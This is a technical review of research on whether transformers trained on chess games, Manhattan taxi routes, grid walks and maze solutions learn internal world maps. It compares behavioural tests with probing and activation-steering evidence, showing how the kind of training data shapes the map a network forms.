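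These networks gave only 45 to 52% of their probability to legal moves, compared with 85 to 91% for networks trained on ordinary games. But they had learned part of the rule. Marosi and Antal compared the same two moves by the same piece on pairs of boards, where one move was legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. A network whose predictions didn't depend on the board would rank the moves the same way both times, so it would always get one board wrong. The smallest network ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93 to 97% for the networks trained on ordinary games.

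Much of this knowledge probably comes from related situations. Even in games without checks, players never move their king into an attack or move a pinned piece. In another experiment, Marosi and Antal kept checks in the games but did not train the network to predict the replies. They estimated how much training on the rest of the data helped the network predict those replies. This benefit fell by 63% when they also left out targets from positions where a move could expose the king, but by only 19 to 33% when they instead left out similar numbers of unrelated targets.

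Large sets of human games can therefore teach a network most of the rules, well enough to play legally in the great majority of random positions. Although human games cover a narrow range of strategies, they contain every possible move and examples of nearly every kind of rule. The remaining errors occur mostly where a rule depends on an unusual arrangement of pieces, and more human games will fix them only if those games include such arrangements.

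Marosi and Antal found that even closely related examples may not help. They took their smallest network, which had been trained on data without checks, and gave it 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked. The probability it assigned to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new positions of that kind, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. The same number of examples of forced blocks raised the latter figure to 89%.

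## How do taxi-route models behave after training on shortest routes, noisy routes or random walks?

Chess networks learned most of the rules from large sets of human games, partly because players have good reasons to make nearly every kind of move. By contrast, a driver who wants to arrive quickly has no reason to make most of the turns that a street map allows. If models ever fail to learn the world state from skilled data, they should fail when trained on shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues tested this in Manhattan, using shortest routes, noisy routes and random walks over the same streets.

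### Three ways of crossing Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues started from records of about 15 million New York taxi rides between January and March 2014. They removed duplicates and rides that went outside Manhattan, keeping about 3.4 million, and matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest intersection. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of a two-way street separately. Each street has one of eight compass labels, and no intersection has two exits with the same label, so an origin and a list of labels determine a route. The typical intersection has two exits.

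The shortest routes cover about one in seven possible pairs of endpoints. For the noisy routes, Vafa and colleagues added a random length to each street, drawn from a gamma distribution whose mean and variance both equal the street's real length. If lengths are in metres, a 100-metre block gains about 100 metres, give or take 10, and the total added over a three-kilometre trip varies by only about 55 metres. The noise therefore roughly doubles every distance and mostly changes which of several nearly equal routes is shortest. A street grid has many such near-ties, and 50 noisy maps produced about ten different routes per pair.

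The random walks don't use the taxi records, so they differ from the other routes in their start and end points as well as in the path between them.

| | Shortest | Noisy | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Passes through the data | until overfitting | 5 | 1 |
| Network parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
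| Layers | 12 | 48 | 48 |

Vafa and colleagues trained both sizes of network on each training set and then analysed whichever did better on held-out routes. The smaller network did better only when trained on shortest routes.

### Good directions

All three models give good directions. Vafa and colleagues tested them on pairs of endpoints that were not in the training data, always taking the top prediction, and between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid. The shortest-route model found the true shortest path for 97% of pairs, and 94% of the noisy-route model's routes were shortest on at least one of the 50 noisy maps.

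The models also pass the usual tests for a world model. Their top prediction is a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, compared with 3% for an untrained network. A linear probe on the last layer finds the current intersection 91% of the time for the shortest-route model, 92% for the noisy-route model and 99% for the random-walk model, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

### Recognising corners and surviving detours

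The models differ much more on the compression, distinction and detour tests. The detour rows give the share of routes that stayed valid.

| Test | Shortest | Noisy | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| No detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Random detours, 1% of turns | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
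| Random detours, 10% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Random detours, 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Random detours, 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial detours, 10% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial detours, 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

Random walks raise distinction recall from about 0.2 to 1.00, but compression only to 0.50. This is the pattern that the loss argument predicts.

The other two models' low distinction scores could partly reflect the 1% threshold, which penalizes models that avoid pointless turns. Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with thresholds from 10% down to one in a million, and neither model's recall rose above 0.34. The threshold is therefore a less likely explanation, although a model that imitated shortest routes perfectly could give a pointless turn a probability below one in a million.

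The compression scores of the shortest-route and noisy-route models have a different problem. The test histories are random walks, which these models never saw in training. A low score may mean that they lose track of the car on such walks, and it doesn't show how well they recognise a corner reached by two routes like those in training.

The detour results are easier to interpret. Shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so when detours replace 1% of turns, about 68% of routes should have no detour. The shortest-route model completed 69%, so it must have failed after nearly every detour, whereas a person who knew the streets would usually need only a few extra blocks to recover from one wrong turn. The noisy-route model's training routes average about 52 turns, so about 59% should have no detour. It completed 52% with random detours and 64% with adversarial ones. Judging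 by the standard errors, each completion rate is based on only about 100 routes, so the difference between the two models is probably not meaningful.

### What the noisy routes rule out

The shortest-route model is much smaller than the random-walk model and was trained on far less data, so its results alone can't show that shortest routes are the problem.

The noisy-route model is much more informative. It has the same network as the random-walk model, and its training set has fourteen times as many tokens as the shortest-route set. Over five passes through those routes, it processed about 8.4 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as the random-walk model. Yet it recovers no more structure than the shortest-route model. Its compression score is half as high, its distinction scores are about the same, and it does just as badly after a detour.

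MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* reports that the researchers suggest random sequences helped because they show a wider variety of possible next steps. The noisy-route results refine this explanation. As the loss argument predicted, including more routes for the same trip did not help when hardly any of them included a wrong turn.

Later experiments suggest that network size and length of training matter little too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a 12-layer network on the shortest routes for 30 passes, or about 3.6 billion tokens. It scored 0.108 for compression, 0.210 for distinction recall and 0.692 with 1% detours, nearly the same as the original model. They also trained the network to predict up to eight tokens ahead, with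 extra terms to keep its internal states consistent. The best version reached only 0.143 for compression and 0.733 with detours.

A network about the same size as the shortest-route network does well when trained on random walks. Teoh and colleagues trained one with 88 million parameters in the ordinary way, and Beckmann and colleagues ran the original tests on it and on the three networks released by Vafa and colleagues. With adversarial detours at 75% of turns, this small random-walk network completed 77.5% of routes and Vafa and colleagues' larger one completed 63.1%, while the noisy-route network completed 0.2% and the shortest-route network none. The two random-walk networks had practically the same compression score, 0.52. The comparison with the shortest-route network is imperfect, because the small random-walk network has four times as many layers and made six passes through its training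 data.

The number of distinct routes is the remaining confound. Beckmann and colleagues also trained their own small network on random walks and tested it at several points during training, which allows a rough comparison at similar amounts of data.

| Network | Tokens processed | Long trips that stay on the map | 75% adversarial detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy routes, finished | 8.4 billion | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
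| Random walks, 10,000 updates | 0.66 billion | 48.5% | 29.0% | 0.08 |
| Random walks, 45,000 updates | 2.9 billion | 87.0% | 59.5% | 0.33 |
| Random walks, 300,000 updates | 20 billion | 95.0% | 77.0% | 0.48 |

After 10,000 updates, the random-walk network had processed less than half as many tokens as the noisy-route training set contains. It was clearly worse than the noisy-route network on long trips without detours, but it completed 29% of the routes with heavy detours, which the noisy-route network almost never did. The difference in how they handle detours therefore seems to come mainly from the kind of route they were trained on rather than the amount of data.

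On compression, however, the random-walk network scored 0.08 at that point, barely above the noisy-route network's 0.05, and its score rose only with much more training. Some of the gap between 0.05 and 0.50 in the original experiment may therefore reflect the larger number of random walks. The comparison is rough because it uses a narrower network and a single training run.

### What a clean test would need

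A clean test would use the same network, number of distinct routes and number of passes for every kind of route. There are only about 21 million pairs of intersections, and each pair normally has one shortest route, so a set of 91 million shortest routes is impossible. The set of random walks would have to shrink instead, to about 120 million tokens.

The routes would also need the same endpoints. Taxi rides are concentrated in areas where people take taxis, while the random walks start equally often at every intersection. Some of the random-walk model's advantage could therefore come from training on streets that taxis seldom use, rather than from more varied turns. Computing the shortest route between the two ends of each random walk would remove this difference. But these routes would be short, since Beckmann and colleagues found that a random walk typically ends only nine moves from its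 origin. Random walks between taxi endpoints would test the same thing over longer distances.

It would also help to train a model on shortest routes with an occasional random turn. If a few of these turns per hundred gave most of the benefit of random walks, recovering from mistakes would matter more than wandering all over the map. The evaluation should include both sensible and random histories, so that neither model is tested only on unfamiliar ones.

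### Why half the compression tests fail

The random-walk model's low compression score is surprising because its training routes reach the same corner in many ways. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model often fails to recognise when two histories have led to the same state. It passed every time when they checked only the next turn, but its score fell to 0.50 when they checked full continuations.

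Vafa and colleagues also found that compression gets worse as the number of two-way streets at the current intersection rises. They don't explain why. One possibility is that two-way streets let a car arrive from more directions and leave by more exits, so the routes leading there differ more and the model's predictions for two routes can disagree on more turns. They plot this relationship only for the shortest-route model, so it may not account for the random-walk model's failures.

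The threshold also has a large effect. With a cut-off of 10%, the random-walk model's compression score is 0.16. At one in 10,000, it scores 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for distinction recall, a considerably better result than at the standard threshold. It still scores highest for compression there, as the other two models score 0.36 and 0.29. At one in a million, its compression score rises to 0.99, but this is misleading because the model now gives even many illegal turns enough probability to count as accepted, and distinction recall falls to 0.11.

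Beckmann and colleagues later found that the compression score depends heavily on the distance left to the destination. They took pairs of 12-move routes to the same intersection and changed only the destination. The random-walk model scored 0.98 when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away and 0.17 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Because the pairs of routes stayed the same, the drop is unlikely to come from the model failing to recognize that both routes lead to the same intersection. Longer trips produce more illegal turns, any of which can make a pair fail.

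Vafa and colleagues draw the current intersection and the destination at random from the whole map, which produces many long trips that random walks rarely contain. The score of 0.50 they report is therefore an average over easy short trips and hard long ones, and doesn't mean that the model confuses half the intersections in Manhattan.

### Redrawing Manhattan from the models' routes

To show what the failures look like, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by each model's routes. They sampled one route from the model for each of 6,400 random pairs of endpoints. Their algorithm keeps every intersection in its true place and follows the routes turn by turn. When a turn matches a real street, the algorithm draws that street. At an illegal turn, it invents a street with the turn's label, leading to whichever nearby intersection lets the route continue longest. In the main version, each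 intersection can have at most four streets, and each street can be at most half a mile long.

The method resolves ambiguities in the model's favour, but the resulting maps are still tangled. The random-walk model's map has streets labelled northwest that run east, and many that would need flyovers to cross others. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa describes invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal trips across the grid. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes into any map it built under these limits. Allowing more streets per intersection, or streets up to a mile long, did not produce a coherent map for any of the three models.

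The maps are a poor way to rank the models, because the random-walk model's routes contain about 60% more turns than the shortest-route model's and so add more streets to the map. Random endpoints also make the task harder than the earlier skill test. About 20% of the random-walk model's routes were invalid, compared with 25% for the shortest-route model and 35% for the noisy-route model. But the maps were still incoherent when Vafa and colleagues used 50,000 routes between endpoints like those in training, even though more than 95% of those routes were valid.

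Occasional wrong turns from a model with a perfect map would not be enough to explain the tangle. Vafa and colleagues tested this by taking correct routes, changing the label of a random turn in as many of them as the model got wrong, and running the same algorithm. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan than the model's map was.

The control doesn't cover every kind of error. After one changed label, the rest of the route still fits the streets from the next corner, so the algorithm can usually repair the error with a short false street between neighbouring corners. But a model with a perfect map could mistake its position for a corner half a mile away. It would then continue with turns that are legal there, and the algorithm would draw a long false street to make them fit. Many such errors could produce a tangled reconstructed map even if the model's own map were correct.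 Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the random-walk network and concluded that this is roughly what happens.

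## Is there a faithful map inside the taxi models, and does it depend on the data?

Vafa and colleagues judged the taxi models by their routes and concluded that even the random-walk model has an incoherent map of Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues read and edited the activations of the same network and found an accurate map of intersections and streets. They traced the illegal turns mainly to errors in how the network tracks its position on that map. When they ran the same measurements on the networks trained on shortest routes and on noisy routes, they found much less of a map.

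The two teams disagree less than it seems, because a network that sometimes makes errors in tracking its position fails Vafa and colleagues' definition, however good its internal map is. Whether the errors come from the map or the tracking still matters for choosing training data, because data that fill in missing streets may not help a network that already represents the streets correctly but tracks its position unreliably.

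### Reading and moving the taxi's position

As the network processes a ride, it keeps a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token, the residual stream, which each of its 48 layers reads and adds to. Beckmann and colleagues averaged this vector over many visits to each intersection $v$ and subtracted the overall average:

$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}.$$

Details that differ from visit to visit, such as the destination, tend to average out, which leaves a direction for the intersection itself. To find the taxi in a new ride, the researchers check which intersection's average is closest.

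At layer 18, this difference-of-means method found the right intersection 99.7% of the time in unseen random walks, slightly more often than a trained linear probe (98.1%). It was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections, and 78% of the time for the worst one.

To test whether the network uses these directions, Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi. Suppose intersection X is just west of the destination and intersection T is just south of it. After a ride that ends at X, the network should go east. At layer 11, they changed the activations $h$ to

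$$h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X.$$

If the network now represents the taxi as being at T, its next move should be north, even though its input still describes a ride to X. In 200 such scenes, the network made the right move for T 93.0% of the time after the edit, 8.0% of the time when the edit used the direction of a random intersection instead, and never without an edit. In a larger test of 24,877 scenes, the edit succeeded in most scenes for 94.0% of target intersections. These scenes are easy because the taxi has made one move and needs only one more.

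### Streets and a running position

The intersection averages also encode which moves are legal. When Beckmann and colleagues passed the averages from layer 31 straight to the network's output step and counted every move with a probability above 1% as legal, they got exactly the right set for 99.4% of intersections.

A list of exits doesn't show where each street leads, so they also ran a street steering test. They gave the network a short prompt with averaged activations that belonged to no particular ride, added the direction for one intersection, and then fed in a move. They then checked which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. It matched the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, and the correct direction was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

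They also trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, to predict the next intersection from the activations on ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the activation directions that represent intersections also encode latitude and longitude. A probe might partly learn to find the intersection one block east from its coordinates instead of using a stored street. The steering test avoids that problem, but its results are erratic. In a smaller random-walk network, its top-five accuracy fell from 59% to 32% late in training, even as the probes improved.

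The network seems to update a running estimate of its position from its recent positions, rather than work it out from the whole list of moves each time. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the position information stored at earlier tokens reduced the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%, whereas erasing the directions associated with the earlier moves left it at 99.0%. Keeping just the last six positions was enough for 91.7% accuracy.

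### The goal compass

Besides representing the streets, the network has to choose a route. Beckmann and colleagues grouped ride states by the direction of the destination, averaged the activations in each group, and found a plane in the activations, which they call the goal compass, where the angle gives that direction. When they fixed the angle at each of 16 bearings, the taxi's overall direction over the next 12 moves was typically within about 18° of the chosen one. When they removed this plane from the activations, the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, but at least 99.5% of moves remained legal.

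Random walks can teach a network to head for a destination because each sequence starts with its endpoint. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) derives the best predictions for random walks with a fixed endpoint and length on an open grid. If the endpoint is $d$ blocks due east and $\tau$ steps remain,

$$P(\text{east}) = \tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac{d}{\tau}\right)^2, \qquad P(\text{west}) = \tfrac14\left(1-\tfrac{d}{\tau}\right)^2,$$

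and north and south split the rest equally. With four blocks to go and 20 steps left, the next step is east 36% of the time and west 16%. With 100 steps left, east falls to 27%. The taxi network doesn't know how many steps remain, so its best prediction averages over the possible lengths, but it still favours moves towards the destination.

### How the network loses its place

The network represents 4,516 intersections as directions in 1,600 dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Just 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variance among them. Fitting in more directions than there are dimensions is an example of superposition, which Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, describes as storing extra features in almost orthogonal directions. She expects to find it in the residual stream, where Beckmann and colleagues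 found the taxi map.

Many of the taxi directions are much closer together than that. The angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other direction averages 48°, so when the taxi is at one intersection, the reading for the most similar other intersection is about two-thirds as strong. If the signal for the true position weakens, or other activity in the same dimensions grows, the wrong intersection can give the strongest reading.

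The signal generally weakens as the destination gets farther away. It did so in 86.5% of cases when Beckmann and colleagues replaced a near destination with a far one and changed nothing else. The interfering activity, which they call noise, grows with the number of moves taken. The worst case is a taxi that has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such states make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary random walks, but 5.4% in rides between the kinds of endpoints that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their maps. On those rides, 57% of the illegal turns came from these states.

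Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by what the activations showed just before each one:

- In 25%, the strongest signal was for a wrong intersection whose direction overlapped with the true one.
- In 24%, the true intersection was still strongest, but other active intersections supported an illegal move.
- In 29%, the true signal was so weak that an almost unrelated intersection had taken over.
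- In 16%, a separate signal that promotes stopping was active, and the position signal was also noisy.

Most of the remaining cases were chance draws of moves to which the network had assigned a very low probability. Removing the noise while keeping the true signal cut the total probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90%, depending on the group, so the position errors cause most of these illegal turns.

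Position errors explain less of the detour and compression failures than of the illegal turns. When Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's direction after every move, the share of map-drawing rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success on adversarial detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The edit removed about two-thirds of the illegal rides, but only about a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. A stronger edit might have removed more, but some failures are of a different kind. For example, the network stopped in the wrong place on about 11% of the detoured rides.

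The activations also confirm that failed compression tests do not result from errors about the current intersection. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the test.

The share of invalid routes also overstates how often the model uses streets that don't exist. In the rides Beckmann and colleagues generated, the taxi reached its destination 81% of the time and made an illegal turn 8.5% of the time. The other 10% or so used only real streets but stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves. If the routes Vafa and colleagues generated were similar, about half of the 20% they counted as invalid contained no illegal turn.

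### Intersections with the same legal moves

The network tends to give intersections with the same legal moves similar directions, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. Superposition therefore causes fewer illegal turns than it would if the network arranged the intersections at random. The map has 104 sets of legal moves, and 91% of intersections have a direction closer to the average for their own set than to the average for any other. That figure is somewhat inflated because each average includes the intersection being tested, which makes the test easy for very small groups. By a stricter measure, 61% of intersections have exactly the same legal moves as the intersection with the most similar direction.

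This arrangement makes many position errors harmless. If the network confuses two intersections that both have exits north and east, either move will be legal, and it can then use its earlier positions to correct the estimate. On the map-drawing rides, it recovered from about two-thirds of its position errors within five moves. In those cases, the wrong intersection typically had all the same legal moves as the true one, compared with only about a third of the legal moves when an overlapping intersection led to an illegal turn.

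In 2025, Vafa and colleagues treated a tendency to group states by their legal next moves as a sign that models had not learned the true state. The random-walk network has this tendency, but it also distinguishes nearly every intersection. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* reports a similar result in small transformers, whose activations separated three positions even though obstacles gave them identical next-step odds. The paper attributes this extra detail partly to the architecture, because a transformer can easily compute a position on an open grid by averaging the moves so far.

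Beckmann and colleagues suggest that training preserves the grouping because the grouping limits the damage from interference. This is plausible, but they did not compare the network with one that had an equally good map and no grouping. Placing similar intersections close together could also make the network confuse them more often.

### The map depends on the routes

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on all three networks released by Vafa and colleagues, using each network's best layer for each test. They read positions on unseen rides of the kind each network was trained on, so unfamiliar routes can't explain the low position scores, though they might explain low compression scores.

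| Measurement | Shortest | Noisy | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection found by street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

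As in the behavioural tests, the noisy-route network shows that neither network size nor the amount of training explains the gap. The endpoints could still explain some of it, because in the first two rows, an intersection that taxis rarely visit counts as much as a busy one.

The legal-move row, like the distinction scores, may be unfair to the goal-directed networks because it counts only moves with a probability above 3%. Their street-probe scores are low partly because the current position is hard to read from these networks. A similar probe for the current intersection was right 50% of the time on the shortest-route network and 33% on the noisy-route network, compared with over 99% on the random-walk networks.

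The goal-directed networks learned a compass that affects their moves. Its errors are only a little larger than the random-walk network's and far below the 90° expected by chance. This fits the loss argument, since good directions depend on where the destination is.

They also have parts of a map, but they lack one that covers most of Manhattan and reliably guides their moves. Averaged over all scenes, the teleportation edit raised the rate of the target move from 3.8% to 26.8% in the shortest-route network and from 6.3% to 31.5% in the noisy-route network.

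### Why another probe was right 91% of the time

The 12.7% for the shortest-route network need not contradict Vafa and colleagues, whose linear probe found the current intersection 91% of the time, because the two figures measure different things. The 91% is an average over positions in rides, so busy intersections count for more. The 12.7% is the share of intersections that pass a 90% cut-off, so an intersection read correctly 85% of the time counts as a failure. Vafa and colleagues also used the network's last layer, while Beckmann and colleagues used the sixth of 12.

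The method of reading the position also affects the result. In a separate experiment on the shortest-route network, Beckmann and colleagues found the right intersection 92.3% of the time with a trained probe, but only 53.9% with difference-of-means directions. The probe result is close to that of Vafa and colleagues, so the measurements don't conflict.

However, the probe's directions were worse for changing the network's behaviour. Teleportation succeeded 20.5% of the time with them and 35.5% with difference-of-means directions, compared with 2.5% without an edit. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar pattern in three language models. They compared directions of the form

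$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the averages for two classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that compensates for this variation, and a large one gives nearly the plain difference of means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for changing the output was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading the concept in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

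A probe can even succeed by using directions that barely affect the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that a linear regression probe gives each principal direction of the activations the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the quantity being read, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction with a hundredth of the variance and the same covariance gets a hundred times the weight.

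They tested this on the small transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on a process with hidden states. A probe without the penalty decoded the network's beliefs about those states almost perfectly, but editing the network along the probe's directions hardly changed its predictions. A probe with a suitable penalty found directions that changed the predictions as expected. The taxi probes classify intersections instead of estimating a quantity, so this formula does not apply to them exactly, but the same problem could arise.

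The shortest-route network therefore computes more about its position than the 12.7% suggests, though that information probably guides its turns less than the 91% suggests. For the random-walk network, the choice of method hardly matters, since both methods recover the position almost perfectly.

### Where random walks run short

Random walks cover the streets well, but a typical one ends only 9 moves from its origin, compared with 32 for the trips used to draw the maps. After 60 moves, a training walk has at most about 40 left, and its destination is the place where those moves end. On an open grid, 40 random steps end 20 or more blocks away only about 0.4% of the time.

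The training set has 4.7 billion tokens, enough to visit each of the 21 million pairs of intersection and destination more than 200 times if the visits were spread evenly. But most visits are to pairs in which the intersection is close to the destination. Because the world state includes the destination, visiting every intersection many times is not enough to cover all the states. The number of moves already taken also matters, even though it doesn't affect which turns are legal.

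Adversarial detours expose this gap by repeatedly pushing the taxi away from its destination. In the detoured rides, 32.3% of states had at least 40 moves behind them and 20 to go, compared with 0.4% in ordinary random walks. Individual forced turns did not disrupt the position signal more than the network's own turns did. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding long, distant trips to the training data but did not test the idea.

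A random-walk network can also be made more reliable without changing the data source. Teoh and colleagues' small random-walk network, which trained for longer, represents the intersections about as well as the large one. On the map-drawing trips, it lost its place on 0.56% of moves, compared with 1.52% for the large network, and recovered within five moves 91% of the time.

The large network wanders, but it can take fairly direct routes without further training, even though it was trained entirely on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues compared training walks that stopped at the destination with walks that passed through it early and continued, and found a direction in the network's activations that separates the two cases. Shifting the activations along this direction cut the average length of successful routes from 3.72 to 1.26 times the shortest possible. The share of rides that ended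 at the destination fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%.

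## Do exploring and goal-directed training produce different mechanisms in grids, mazes and link networks?

All the rides in the taxi networks' training data took place on the same map of Manhattan, so the networks could store that map in their weights. If the map changes with every sequence, a network has to rebuild it from its input each time, and training can teach it only how to do this. Exploratory data has a much less consistent advantage in such settings.

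### A new map in every sequence

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, on 4×4 grids whose cells have random two-letter names. A sequence alternates names and moves, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", and each sequence uses new names. The weights can therefore store the rule that a step east and a step west cancel out, but not the fact that cd lies east of ab.

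The exploring network, called the Foraging Model, learned to predict a million random walks of 120 steps. If a walk begins "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh NORTH", the next name has to be ab, because the walk has returned to its first cell. At most 15 of the 120 steps can enter a new cell, and no network could predict that cell's name. About 40 others undo the previous step, so the network only has to copy the name before last. In the remaining 65 or more, it has to use a longer stretch of the walk to recognise a cell already visited.

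The planning network trained on a million shortest-path tasks. Each prompt contained a walk that visits all 16 cells exactly once, followed by a start and a goal, and only the path between them counted towards the loss. The network still has to use the walk to work out where the two cells lie relative to each other.

Baumgartner and colleagues trained the planning network further on prompts that contained random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead of complete tours. They did not train the exploring network to plan.

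### How each network works out positions

In the exploring network, a linear probe for a cell's coordinates improves from an $R^2$ of 0.15 after the first layer to 0.93 at layer 8. The directions for the two coordinates are almost perpendicular. In the last two layers, the cells group by their available moves instead, with the four central cells in a single cluster. This resembles the grouping by legal moves in the taxi network.

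To find out at which layer this map replaces the list of moves, Baumgartner and colleagues erased the activations at all earlier direction words, from a chosen layer onwards, and had the network complete a loop. For loops of 4 to 12 moves, accuracy was near zero when erasing began at early layers and 100% when it began at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the network had already copied the information it needed from the direction words to other positions. For a simple back-and-forth, erasing from layer 2 onwards did no harm, because several first-layer attention heads look up the name before last.

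In both planning networks, accuracy recovered only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, and the networks depended on the direction words throughout. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these networks keep recomputing positions from the path and never consolidate them into a map, and that the extra training on random walks did not change this.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the exploring network's map. A network needs to produce only one name to complete a loop, whereas the planning networks had to get a whole path right, so a sharp change at each step could look gradual over the whole path. A network might also store its map at the direction words, in which case erasing them would destroy the map too.

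The probe scores cover only the exploring network. For the planning networks, the comparison relies on the few directions in which activations vary most. In those directions, the original planning network has almost identical representations of cells that mirror each other across the middle of the grid. But it solved its own task perfectly, which required telling those cells apart, so the distinction must lie in directions that the plots leave out.

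### Larger grids and other walks

On 5×5 grids, larger than any in training, the exploring network predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time. The original planning network solved 3.6% of tasks that required crossing a 5×5 grid from edge to edge, and 0% of tasks with a walk length other than the one it trained on. After the extra training, the planning network solved over 97% of tasks with walks of 10 to 50 steps, 42.2% on 5×5 grids and 17.4% on 6×6 grids. A valid step is much easier to produce than a complete shortest path, so these figures don't measure how much better the exploring network's map is.

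The exploring network's accuracy fell from 100% after two or three steps to 71% after about 11, and passed 96% only beyond 30 steps. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the network relies on turning back at first and later switches to its map. Turning back is always legal, so a perfect predictor's accuracy would not dip in this way.

The original planning network's fragility may have little to do with planning. A walk that visits every cell of a 4×4 grid once can follow only 552 routes, so a million prompts repeat each route about 1,800 times. The random walks were far more varied, and the exploring network received a training signal at every step. Isolating the effect of the goal would require training a planning network on random-walk prompts from the start, or training the exploring network to plan.

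Depth may also matter. *MapFormer* (2025) argues that transformers can't build this kind of map without the right built-in structure, but the standard transformers it tests have at most four layers, while the exploring network needed eight.

### Mazes that the prompt spells out

Transformers trained only on the shortest solutions to mazes still form internal maps that affect their behaviour. This seems to contradict the idea that a network needs exploration data to form a map. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave each network a prompt listing every open connection in the maze in random order, followed by the start and the target, and the network had to write out the path.

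One of their networks trained on mazes with forks and the other on mazes made only of corridors. In the first, linear probes could read more than 90% of the walls from a single token in an early layer. The second had no clear linear map. On 6×6 mazes with forks, the first network reached the target 99.2% of the time, and 84.0% of its paths crossed no walls. The second reached the target 94.5% of the time, but only 37.5% of its paths crossed no walls. Both trained on solution paths, so the difference can't come from exploring data. Mazes with forks may have forced the first network to use more of the layout, though the networks also differed in size and training.

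Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) added causal evidence in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, from two networks that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. Each connection in the prompt consists of two neighbouring cells followed by a semicolon. At each semicolon, some first-layer attention heads attend to the cells one or three tokens back and combine them.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and found features for individual connections. Switching on a feature could send the path through an opening that was not in the prompt. This worked in 35% of cases in the network they call Stan. Switching features off worked less well, and it always failed in Stan because the prompts for those tests were too long for it to handle.

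This shows that goal-directed training can produce a map that guides a network's behaviour. But it is weak evidence about the taxi networks, because a maze network can form its map much more easily. Its prompt contains every connection, including those that no shortest path uses. To represent a connection, the network only has to combine two tokens from a few positions earlier. A taxi network trained on shortest routes is never given the streets that those routes don't use. It also has to infer its position from the turns, whereas the maze network's last output names the cell it is in.

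### Following instructions through a building

Agents that can see their surroundings also have less need to infer the state. In the Room-to-Room benchmark, an agent moves between fixed viewpoints in a building by following written directions such as "go through the door to the right". In *Take the Scenic Route*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2020) found that the usual training data of shortest paths let agents partly ignore the directions. They built an agent that always took the exit most common in those paths at each viewpoint. Without using the directions, it reached the goal 35% of the time in the training buildings, compared with 12% for random moves and 66% for an agent that used both vision and language.

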